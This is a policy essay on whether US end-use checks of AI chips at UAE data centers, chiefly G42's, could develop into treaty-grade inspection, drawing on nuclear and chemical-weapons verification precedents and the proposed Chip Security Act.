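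This silence does not establish whether US officials inspected G42. The administration might plausibly have publicized a successful inspection to defend the July rule, but BIS does not normally publish favorable checks on individual companies. Officials may have inspected G42 quietly before allowing it to receive chips without a license, though the rule did not require them to.

A simple calculation shows how little the silence reveals. Suppose someone begins by thinking that there is a 50 percent chance that officials have inspected G42's data centers. Suppose also that Commerce would keep quiet about 95 percent of such inspections, and would have nothing to announce if there had been none. After hearing nothing, that person should put the chance of an inspection at

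(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.49.

The estimate falls by about one percentage point. The numbers are illustrative, but the result will be similar whenever the government keeps nearly all its inspections secret.

#### What the public lists can add

BIS's two public blacklists are an exception to the secrecy. But BIS added and removed the Emirati entries in fiscal year 2022, before it issued its first controls on advanced AI chips, so those changes cannot reflect failed checks under those controls.

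Later Entity List entries would need the same care. Listing a Dubai trading company would show nothing about a data center in Abu Dhabi unless BIS tied the company to it. A listing might also rest on intelligence or a criminal investigation, without an end-use check.

G42 was presumably not on the Unverified List in July 2026, because it would have made little sense for BIS to free it from licensing while it was listed. But that does not show G42 had passed a check. BIS might never have visited, or it might have failed to complete a visit and still not listed the company, as usually happened in the Russia and Belarus cases that Commerce's inspector general reviewed.

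#### What Congress has asked

Congressional committees can request information that the public cannot see. Lawmakers wrote to Lutnick twice in August 2026. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren asked whether Commerce had analyzed the risk that organizations linked to China's military or intelligence agencies might gain access to G42's chips, and requested copies of any analysis.

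Two weeks later, Representatives Sydney Kamlager-Dove and Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, sent a letter requesting the documents behind the July decision and the text of any agreement with the UAE on export controls or diversion, with a deadline of September 2 (Office of Rep. Kamlager-Dove, 2026). The request suggests that even senior members of the committee that oversees BIS had not seen the full terms.

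Neither letter includes a direct question about how many UAE data centers officials had visited or what they had counted. If BIS relied on inspection reports for the July decision, a complete answer to the House letter should include them. If it included none, that would be much stronger evidence than the public silence that no inspections took place, although BIS might still have made visits that played no part in the decision.

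In January 2026, the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* urged Commerce to publish the "rigorous security and reporting requirements" it had set for G42 and Humain, so that chipmakers and data-center operators would know what standard to meet. Publishing them would have shown outsiders what officials were supposed to check, but not whether the companies passed.

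### Does the UAE protect the technology?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) bases its case for trusting the UAE more on the U.S.-UAE relationship than on inspections. Its release, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), cites the defense partnership and the UAE's help against Iran, much the same reasons the July rule gives. The release also refers to the UAE's "commitment to preventing the diversion and misuse of sensitive U.S. technology", as quoted in Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A*. BIS could have strengthened its case with evidence that the UAE had kept this commitment.

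An unnamed American official told the Wall Street Journal that the UAE had shown itself to be a reliable ally by choosing to fight beside the United States (*U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, in Hindustan Times). Joining the war carried risks for the UAE, but a dependable military partner can still fail to notice that a company in Dubai is renting chips on behalf of someone in Shanghai.

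There is better evidence that the UAE responds to American pressure. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Cold War*, which relays another Wall Street Journal report, the CIA sent an officer to Abu Dhabi in 2023 to assess Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and chairman of G42. American officials raised concerns about China, and G42 removed Huawei equipment and tightened compliance procedures. This fits Helberg's testimony that the UAE addresses problems when Washington raises them, but Washington must first discover those problems.

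In November 2026, the UAE also joined the United States and eight other countries in signing a declaration against the unauthorized transfer or misuse of AI technology (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). Signing shows that the government publicly accepts this aim, but not what any data center has done with its chips.

#### The missile allegation

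The most serious allegation against G42 is that it gave Huawei technology that China used to improve its PL-15 and PL-17 air-to-air missiles. US intelligence agencies learned of this in 2022, the Financial Times reported, according to Middle East Eye. The technology reportedly included software to optimize the missiles' flight. The account relies on unnamed sources.

Other organizations have repeated the allegation, which can make the evidence seem broader than it is. A 2025 brief by the think tank FDD attributes its account to the Financial Times. A minority staff report from the Senate Banking Committee also refers to reports that G42 supplied technology that helped China's missiles. The accounts differ on an important detail, since the Senate report calls the technology American and Middle East Eye describes it as G42's.

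If the allegation is true, it is a strong reason to examine G42's dealings with Chinese partners closely. The alleged transfer took place before the US extended its chip controls to the UAE and before G42 removed Huawei equipment. It involved software rather than missing AI servers, so an officer who counted every chip in G42's racks would not have detected it.

The Senate staff report also questions how completely G42 separated itself from China, citing reporting that suggests the company moved its Chinese holdings to a new investment firm after promising to divest them. Such a transfer would matter most when BIS tried to establish who owned a customer or who would benefit from its work. Officials investigating it would need ownership records and probably help from financial investigators.

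#### The wider risk of diversion

Warren objected that the UAE does not belong to any of the four multilateral groups that coordinate export controls. The Commerce Department acknowledges this in its guide for exporters but adds that the UAE applies controls in line with those groups' lists. The UAE's absence from these groups and its large reexport trade show an opportunity for diversion, but they do not establish that anyone has diverted chips from a data center.

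Warren also cited reports that Commerce staff had warned the technology could reach China and that the administration had overruled career staff. If those reports are accurate, specialists considered the risk serious. She quoted another report that intercepted communications showed China hoped to use its relationship with G42 to steal American technology. That report describes China's intention but doesn't establish whether G42 would have helped.

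Four days before President Trump's second inauguration, Sheikh Tahnoon and others agreed to invest $500 million for 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company started by the Trump family, according to Hindustan Times. The White House has denied any conflict of interest. The investment is a good reason to want proof that doesn't depend on the administration's assurances, though it is not evidence that chips have gone missing.

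In an older dispute about access, an unnamed spokesperson for the House Select Committee on China said that the UAE's ambassador had "personally intervened" to stop committee staff from meeting G42 and Emirati officials, according to WebJosh's *UAE blocks meetings between AI firm G42 and U.S. congressional staffers*. Congressional staff are not BIS officers, so the incident does not show that the UAE has blocked an end-use check. If the account is right, though, the government was willing to control who could question G42.

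Just Security argues that the July rule increased the risk. It says export licenses had limited China's remote access to data centers in the UAE, and that those limits ended when the licenses were no longer needed. This is a rare indication of what the unpublished license conditions covered. BIS restored a limit on remote access in November, but only above a threshold of computing power, and without a general duty to admit inspectors.

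Neither of the August letters identifies an AI chip that left a UAE data center illegally, or a prohibited customer that used one. The critics have shown reasons to worry, and the administration has shown that the UAE cooperates when asked. A dated count of the chips at one of G42's sites, compared with Nvidia's sales records, would be better evidence about them than either side's account of the UAE's intentions.

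## Whether the visits could become treaty-grade inspection

End-use checks could give an inspection system for AI data centers some of its staff, records and experience. But the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could not create a treaty-grade system just by making more visits, because treaty inspection requires the host state to accept, by agreement, both the inspectors and the limits they check. The UAE has made such agreements for other technologies. Its comprehensive nuclear safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has been in force since 2003, and its Additional Protocol, which widens the inspectors' access, since 2010. It is also a party to the Chemical Weapons Convention. The UAE therefore seems to have no objection in principle to foreign inspectors, but it has not publicly agreed to admit any to a data center.

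### The six questions applied

The table compares four kinds of visit on the six questions that separate a check from an inspection. The nuclear column follows two IAEA model texts, INFCIRC/153 for safeguards agreements and INFCIRC/540 for the Additional Protocol. The chemical column follows the Chemical Weapons Convention and its Verification Annex, under which the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out inspections.

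| Question | End-use check | Data Center VEU as written | Nuclear safeguards with the Additional Protocol | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding right of access? | None against the host state | Records on site; machines only if the approval letter said so; nothing binding on the host state | Yes, against the state (INFCIRC/153, paragraphs 71–77; INFCIRC/540, Articles 4–5) | Yes, at declared sites and, after a challenge, at any location (Article IX) |
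| Declaration to check against? | Papers for particular shipments | Half-yearly inventory of goods received under the authorization | All nuclear material, plus related sites, research and manufacturing (INFCIRC/540, Article 2) | Weapons, production facilities and many chemical plants (Articles III and VI) |
| Choice of place and time? | BIS picks the place and negotiates the date | No notice period or frequency | 24 hours' notice for added access, or two hours at a site that inspectors are already visiting | 12 hours' notice before a challenge team reaches the country |
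| Suitable method? | Counting, serial numbers, records | The same, plus customer lists | Measurement, seals, cameras, environmental samples | Chemical samples, records, interviews |
| Accepted inspector? | A US law-enforcement agent | US officials | IAEA staff, whom the state can reject in advance | OPCW staff, whom the state can reject in advance |
| Agreed procedure for violations? | BIS decides | BIS could revoke | IAEA Board, then the UN Security Council | OPCW's member states, then the United Nations in grave cases |

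The Data Center VEU improved on the ordinary check mainly by adding a regular inventory and a right to review records on site. It otherwise differed little from the ordinary check, and BIS has since removed it.

The right to request a challenge inspection is the strongest in the table, but no state used it in the Convention's first 25 years. Inspectors instead checked compliance through routine inspections of declared sites. BIS officers carry out well over a thousand checks a year, so they have far more practice visiting companies than anyone has conducting challenge inspections.

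### Whose limits the inspector checks

A BIS officer in Abu Dhabi checks whether a company has obeyed American export rules, which the UAE did not negotiate or sign. An IAEA inspector there checks whether the UAE has kept its own promise not to divert nuclear material to weapons. This is the most important difference between the two kinds of check, and better equipment or more frequent visits would not remove it.

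The lack of a published Emirati commitment limits what BIS can do when a visit finds a violation. If an officer found that an Emirati operator had given a company in Shanghai access to 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips without a license, the operator would have broken the American rule of November 2026. But the UAE would have broken no published commitment, and Emirati law might allow the rental. BIS could punish the operator, but it could not ask the Emirati government to restore an agreed limit, because there is none.

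Export-control limits are also easier to change than treaty limits. BIS can change its rules without asking the UAE, and it did so in July and November 2026. Under Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any party can block an amendment by voting against it, although technical changes follow a simpler procedure. A party can leave the Convention on 90 days' notice, but the limits that inspectors work with under it do not change suddenly.

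The parties to a treaty need not accept the same limits. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows five states to keep nuclear weapons and forbids all its other members from having them. The UAE could likewise accept limits on who uses its data centers without the United States accepting identical ones. The UAE would have to agree to those limits, and states usually do so in return for something they want.

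#### BIS as a host

BIS has experience on the inspected side of the reciprocal model. It administers the regulations that apply the Chemical Weapons Convention and the US Additional Protocol to American companies. When OPCW inspectors visit an American chemical plant, a Commerce Department representative leads the team that accompanies them. If the company refuses entry, the government can ask a court for a warrant.

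BIS lacks that last power in Abu Dhabi. OPCW inspectors have no police powers in the United States either, but American law requires companies to admit them. For inspections of Emirati data centers to work the same way, the UAE would need a law requiring operators to admit inspectors.

The United States also reserved exceptions for itself. The US law implementing the Convention lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, and the US Additional Protocol excludes activities of direct national security significance. An Emirati negotiator could ask for the same exceptions, perhaps for military data centers, and US negotiators would find it awkward to refuse.

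### Declarations and completeness

Nuclear inspectors compare a plant's books with what they find. For chips, the equivalent calculation would be

unaccounted for = opening count + arrivals − removals − closing count.

If a data center starts the year with 20,000 chips, receives 5,000, returns 90 to the supplier and ends with 24,890, then 20,000 + 5,000 − 90 − 24,890 = 20 chips are unaccounted for. A plant that handles uranium powder rarely gets exactly zero from this calculation, because some material sticks to the equipment and every measurement has an error. Chips are easier to safeguard in this respect because they are separate objects with serial numbers, so an honest operator should be able to explain all 20.

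But BIS doesn't have the current inventory figures it would need. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) points out that license applications and export filings show cumulative shipments rather than what is at a site now, and that the general record-keeping rule does not require inventory logs. The paper recommends expanding the rule to require them.

Even a perfect inventory of one hall would not reveal a hall that nobody declared. As Avellar and Grunewald recount, the IAEA once relied heavily on mechanical inspections of known facilities, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons program. It now draws on a much wider range of information about each state. BIS could similarly combine its visits with satellite images, suppliers' records and intelligence, but without a declaration from the UAE, it would have no official list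 to check against that evidence.

Inspectors could check the Abu Dhabi campus for hidden space while companies are still building it, but this will be much harder once the halls are full of servers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, describes how the IAEA examines a nuclear facility's design and visits during construction to make sure that it has no hidden rooms or piping. The paper suggests similar checks for data centers.

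### What an inspector can measure

Arms-control inspectors usually have something physical to measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the outwardly identical SS-25. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 one, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons. The paper argues that AI has no comparable test for harmful outcomes before they occur, because methods for examining the inside of a neural network do not yet give results that experts would generally accept.

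Inspectors also need to know how large a loss matters. The IAEA plans its work around "significant quantities", such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly what a first bomb might require. There is no agreed number for chips. The threshold in the November rule, equal to about 758 H100s, is one candidate. If that many were missing from a hall of 100,000, an officer would need to check 394 randomly chosen chips for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing.

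Chemical weapons inspection is a closer model for AI in one respect, because most of the chemicals it covers have lawful uses. Inspectors look for chemicals that should not be there and compare a plant's activity with its declaration. To protect trade secrets, a state facing a challenge inspection can limit sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals. An equivalent test for AI would report only whether a computation broke an agreed rule.

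Some of the Convention's other protections would defeat an AI inspection, though. Part X of the Verification Annex lets the host cover sensitive equipment, including computers, and log off computer systems. Inspectors at a chemical plant can still take a sample from the reactor, but at a data center the logs and running programs are the evidence. An AI agreement therefore could not copy this clause unchanged.

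### What researchers say about inspecting data centers

Researchers mostly agree that officials could start inspecting data centers now. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as "currently deployable" and calls it the most straightforward method of verification, with the strongest precedent. The paper's main reservations are that visits take a lot of labor and cannot provide continuous monitoring. It also cites Brundage and colleagues, who found that the most demanding level of AI auditing, which includes short-notice inspections and monitoring for active deception, was not yet feasible. These findings are compatible because an inspector can enter a hall and count chips today, but would find it far harder to catch an operator who has prepared a convincing lie about what they are doing.

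The proposals also keep the number of sites small. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would have an international AI agency start trial inspections only late in its development, limit them to the largest clusters, and design them to protect trade secrets. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would concentrate chips in monitored facilities. It expects this to be easy to verify for large data centers because intelligence agencies probably already know where they are. That is plausible for a gigawatt campus in the desert, but an agency could know the location of a campus without knowing who rents its chips.

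*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes joint monitoring of the gates through which chips enter and leave, to cover the time between visits. It cites the START treaty on strategic nuclear arms as a precedent and rates the method as highly feasible, with less than two years of preparation. Inspectors might also install their own cameras facing the chips. Either measure would make it much harder for an operator to sell a rack between visits.

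Verifying the use of the chips is a larger problem. Baker and colleagues divide it into four tasks:

- confirming that the operator really ran the computations it declared
- confirming that those computations complied with the rules
- confirming that the declared machines did no other large-scale work
- confirming that there are no large undeclared clusters.

An end-use check helps mainly with detecting secret data centers, because a chip found in its declared place is not in one. But a cheat will choose the violation that inspectors are worst at detecting. Suppose inspectors have a 95 percent chance of noticing stolen chips and a 5 percent chance of noticing a prohibited remote customer. Anyone who can choose between stealing chips and renting them will rent, so the chance of detection is closer to 5 percent.

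Baker and colleagues identify six approaches that could each cover all four tasks: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure signals such as power use, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The last three, which depend on people, could start soonest, and BIS agents already conduct interviews. The first three are technical and still need research. Baker and colleagues warn that violators could probably get around them until that research has made substantial progress.

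Some of the research needed for treaty-grade inspection is under way. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record evidence at the link between a data center's clusters and the outside world, without touching individual servers. The record could help verify an operator's account of what its machines did. Inspectors would still need other methods to judge whether the work was allowed and to look for hidden clusters.

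### The case for building on the checks

BIS already has an officer in Dubai, where Commerce has kept an enforcement post for more than 20 years. A new inspectorate would need years to build the same local knowledge. The UAE also has a better record of consenting than China, which has refused visits. Commerce reported no Emirati obstruction in the first year of the supercomputer visits, though that is weak evidence of how the government would treat a request to open racks at G42.

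Shipment records could give inspectors a baseline. When South Africa opened its nuclear program to the IAEA in 1991, inspectors had to reconstruct years of past production to judge whether its declaration was complete. With American AI chips, a few suppliers know how many they have made and where most of them first went. Records of later sales are worse. Avellar and Grunewald describe a sales network in which a few large distributors supply many small resellers around the world. The shipment records also would not cover Chinese chips.

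The strongest argument that the visits could become treaty-grade inspection is that the United States controls the supply of chips. Washington can withhold the next generation of chips, so it has a chance to ask for access each time a data center upgrades. A treaty body can report a violation but cannot withhold chips.

A supplier's own checks have become international inspections before. In the 1950s the United States supplied reactors and fuel under bilateral agreements that gave American officials the right to inspect them. Starting with Japan in 1963, it transferred those inspections to the IAEA through three-way agreements with the recipient country and the agency.

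The American nuclear inspectors of the 1950s had a right of access under a signed agreement from the start, and the IAEA could take over that right. BIS has only separate consents, which it cannot transfer.

Avellar and Grunewald make the more modest claim that export enforcement is a good place to test methods that a future AI agreement might need. A failed camera or a bad sampling plan would do much less harm in a commercial dispute with a friendly country than in a treaty with a rival.

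### Objections and replies

#### The checks are one-sided

American officers inspect Emirati sites, and nobody from the UAE inspects American ones in return. A state that sees the visits as an imposition may cooperate as little as it can. But the nuclear agreements of the 1950s were also one-sided, and recipients accepted them because they wanted reactors. The UAE wants chips at least as badly. Such a bargain can work between a supplier and a customer, but it would be much less attractive to China, which makes its own chips.

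#### Washington can change the rules overnight

A company may invest in cameras, logs and staff to satisfy an American rule that the next administration abandons. Both the UAE and American critics have reason to fear rule changes, since the rules could become stricter than the UAE wants or weaker than the critics want.

Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act requires US nuclear cooperation agreements to guarantee that safeguards will continue on the material and equipment supplied for as long as the other country controls them, even if the agreement ends. BIS's rules work in almost the opposite way, since the conditions on G42's chips probably ended when the license requirement did. Congress or BIS could add a similar guarantee to the chip rules, so that a change in licensing policy would not cancel an inspection right.

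#### Inspectors might learn too much

A data center holds its customers' models, which can be worth far more than the servers. An operator may reasonably worry about showing its logs to an agent of a foreign government whose companies compete with those customers. Even a list of sites is sensitive in the Gulf, where Iranian missiles and drones struck data centers in 2026. Baker and colleagues consider the danger that an adversary could use such a list to choose targets, but reply that the United States and the Soviet Union gave each other the locations of their nuclear bases despite that danger.

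One proposed safeguard against theft is for inspectors and operators to run tests on machines that both sides trust and let only a small result, such as "compliant" or "not compliant", leave the building. Until such machines exist, an agreement could let inspectors count chips and read customer records but not copy models or training data.

The IAEA keeps plant details confidential but publishes its overall conclusions about states every year. BIS could likewise report how many Emirati data centers it had visited and whether it had accounted for the chips, without describing anyone's network.

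#### BIS has too few people

BIS has few officials overseas, and they deal with every kind of controlled goods. Even if Congress funds the additional officials BIS requested, most will have other work. But there are few very large data centers, and officers need not do everything in person. Avellar and Grunewald propose using automatic location checks to flag possible problems, video inspections to follow up, and visits only for risky exports and unexplained results.

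Video is cheaper but easier to fake. One proposal is for the inspector to give unpredictable instructions during a live walk through the hall, such as asking staff to open a particular rack or hold up a code. It comes with a warning that AI could generate a false video feed in real time.

#### A visit does not show what the chips are doing

Today, customer records, power data and network logs can narrow down what a computation was for, but they cannot prove it. An agreement could start with limits that inspectors can check, such as how many chips are on a site and which companies have accounts. The limits that matter most for AI safety, such as a ban on training certain models, would have to wait for better methods. If officials claimed to verify such a ban by counting racks, they would create false confidence.

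### Steps from the smallest to the largest

#### Duties for the companies on the UAE list

BIS could start by attaching conditions to Supplement No. 8, the list of UAE recipients that can receive AI chips without a license. Each listed company would give the addresses of its data centers, file regular inventories that include removals, and agree in writing to admit officers within a fixed number of days. The inventories would close much of the declaration gap for American chips. The written consent would close the access gap with the company, but not with the Emirati government.

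BIS could do this by amending its own rules, without a new law. The Export Control Reform Act exempts such rules from the usual requirement to seek public comment beforehand. The amendment would have to state that the duties cover chips already delivered and continue even if BIS changes the license requirement again. G42 and Core42 would be the obvious place to start, because their approval comes up for renewal in April 2027. The UAE's own agencies would be the hardest to include. A company would sign such a promise because it wants to buy chips, but a defense ministry also has military secrets to protect.

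#### A published agreement on access

The US and the UAE could add an annex to their 2025 AI agreement that sets out who may visit, how much notice they must give, what they may examine and what happens if they find a problem. The annex could adopt a rule from the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which a state can object to an inspector in advance but not after it has received notice of a visit. That would let the UAE reject an officer it distrusts without letting it block each inspection.

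The annex could also turn some American rules into shared limits. If the UAE promised to cap the computing power that restricted Chinese companies use in its data centers, an officer who found a violation could ask the Emirati government to correct it under its own commitment. This would close more of the gap than any other step short of a treaty.

The president could probably make such a deal as an executive agreement, without a Senate vote. Under the Case-Zablocki Act, the State Department must send binding agreements to Congress and publish most of them. The UAE would need a law or decree requiring operators to comply. A later president could still withdraw, so the annex should include the kind of continuing guarantee that US law requires for nuclear exports.

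#### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

A trusted server at a known location can help prove where a chip is by sending it a message and timing the reply, which carries a signature that only that chip can produce. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if a server in Abu Dhabi receives the reply within 2 milliseconds of sending the message, the chip must be within about 200 kilometers. A reply from a chip in Shanghai, more than 6,000 kilometers away, would take at least 60 milliseconds.

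Avellar and Grunewald say developers have tested a basic version of location verification on H100 chips, and Nvidia is building its own. They cite estimates of less than $1 million for the software on the chips and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the network of servers. The method does not work while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. An operator can also delay replies to obscure a chip's location, or use unusually fast private lines to mislead a system that expects ordinary internet speeds.

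The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a mechanism of this kind for exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 on March 26, 2026 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*). By July, senators expected to add it to the annual defense bill along with two other bills on chips and chipmaking equipment (Office of Senator Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). By November, the White House had commented on the bills but not endorsed them (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026).

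The Chip Security Act's chances of becoming law improved in early December. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval it needed, agreed to include it in the final defense package. He agreed shortly before a hearing with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, which Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) dates to December 3. Both houses still had to pass the package and the president had to sign it, but the act was likely to become law because Congress has passed a defense bill every year for decades.

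The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account. Nvidia's later actions support his account, though. Eastland reports that the company will require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use software that can track its processors for US government audits. It is unclear whether Nvidia counts G42 among them.

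For the UAE, the bill's provision for on-site audits may matter more than tracking. According to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), the version that the House committee passed also counts periodic on-site audits or inventories as a security mechanism. Commerce would choose which mechanism to require. Because the bill covers exported chips in general, not only licensed ones, Commerce could use it to restore audits for at least some recipients on the UAE list, unless the final text exempts them.

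Rehman, who says she has no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, so an operator could hide evidence before the auditors arrive. The wording does allow this, but it doesn't prevent Commerce from requiring short notice. She also criticizes the deadlines. Commerce would have a year to impose the basic requirement, so if the bill became law in December 2026, it might not apply until December 2027, eight months after G42's approval comes up for renewal. Stronger mechanisms could take about four years.

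The bill would also allow, but not require, Commerce to keep a register of where each exported AI chip is and who uses it. Rehman argues that the register should be compulsory because it could help verify a treaty later. She is right about its value, since a baseline is much easier to build as chips arrive than to reconstruct afterward.

Location checks would be most useful for tracking where chips are between visits and for checking that the inventory is accurate. They would not show who was using a chip. An American law could require location checks on American chips without giving anyone a right to enter an Emirati building.

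#### Accredited auditors

Private auditors could do much of the counting if BIS trained and accredited them. Avellar and Grunewald say no such accreditation system exists. They propose that auditors receive the inventory, rack map and export papers before a visit, check a random sample of serial numbers against the machines, and send BIS photographs and a report.

In the Super Micro indictment, prosecutors allege that smugglers put labels and serial-number stickers on dummy servers, and that one defendant posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm during an inspection. Drawing on the case, Avellar and Grunewald advise auditors to check the credentials of everyone who meets them, look for tampered labels and make sure the machines run. Auditors would get stronger proof by switching on a chip and verifying its identity with its built-in cryptographic key.

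The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) already requires an independent laboratory to test AI chips before certain sales to China. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States, have no financial interest in any party to the sale, and choose the sample itself. These rules would be sensible for data-center auditors too. But the laboratory tests the chips' performance in the United States before export, which requires no foreign government's permission.

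Another option would be to bring the chips to the inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS name random serial numbers and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a US embassy or consulate. They argue that the burden would be small because data centers already replace failed chips. In a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s, operators replaced about 0.45 percent a year. At that rate, a site with 35,000 chips would replace about 158 a year. The newer GB300s approved for G42 would be harder to send because several share a tray in a liquid-cooled rack, so the owner might have to send the whole tray.

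Auditors would help close the staffing gap and could bring technical skills that BIS officers lack. BIS could probably require their reports through its own rules, as it did with the laboratories. It would need a way to share confidential shipment data with them, and they would need the UAE's permission to work there. An Emirati operator may find a private auditor easier to accept than an American police agent, but BIS would have to guard against the conflict of interest that arises when the operator pays the auditor.

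#### A shared inspectorate

In the last step, inspectors would answer to more than one government. The United States and the UAE could inspect each other's data centers or hand the work to an international agency. The UAE's 2025 promise to help pay for American data centers at least as large as its own makes mutual inspection more plausible, because as an investor it could already ask for information about them.

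Baker and colleagues note that states may be more willing to trust an outside agency not to steal secrets or tamper with equipment. But an agency would take longer to set up and would lack the intelligence services of a major power. They suggest a compromise in which a national verification office hires citizens of other countries to conduct interviews. In the Gulf, American and Emirati inspectors could similarly bring engineers from a country that both governments trust.

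A multilateral treaty would need the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting, or Congress could approve the agreement by ordinary legislation. Congress would also have to pass a law giving inspectors access to private American data centers, as it did for chemical plants in 1998. Each other party would need similar laws. An inspectorate created by the agreement could provide neutral inspectors and a procedure for handling violations, which BIS cannot provide alone.

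An inspection agency would still need a limit its members wanted to verify. The United States mainly wants to keep advanced chips from China and a few other countries, and China will not join an agency whose purpose is to enforce that. A limit both might accept, such as safety tests before a company deploys a very powerful model, would require inspectors to examine models and computations rather than where the hardware went. Inspectors could learn from BIS's experience in Abu Dhabi how to enter a data center and account for its chips, but they would have to work out the rest themselves.
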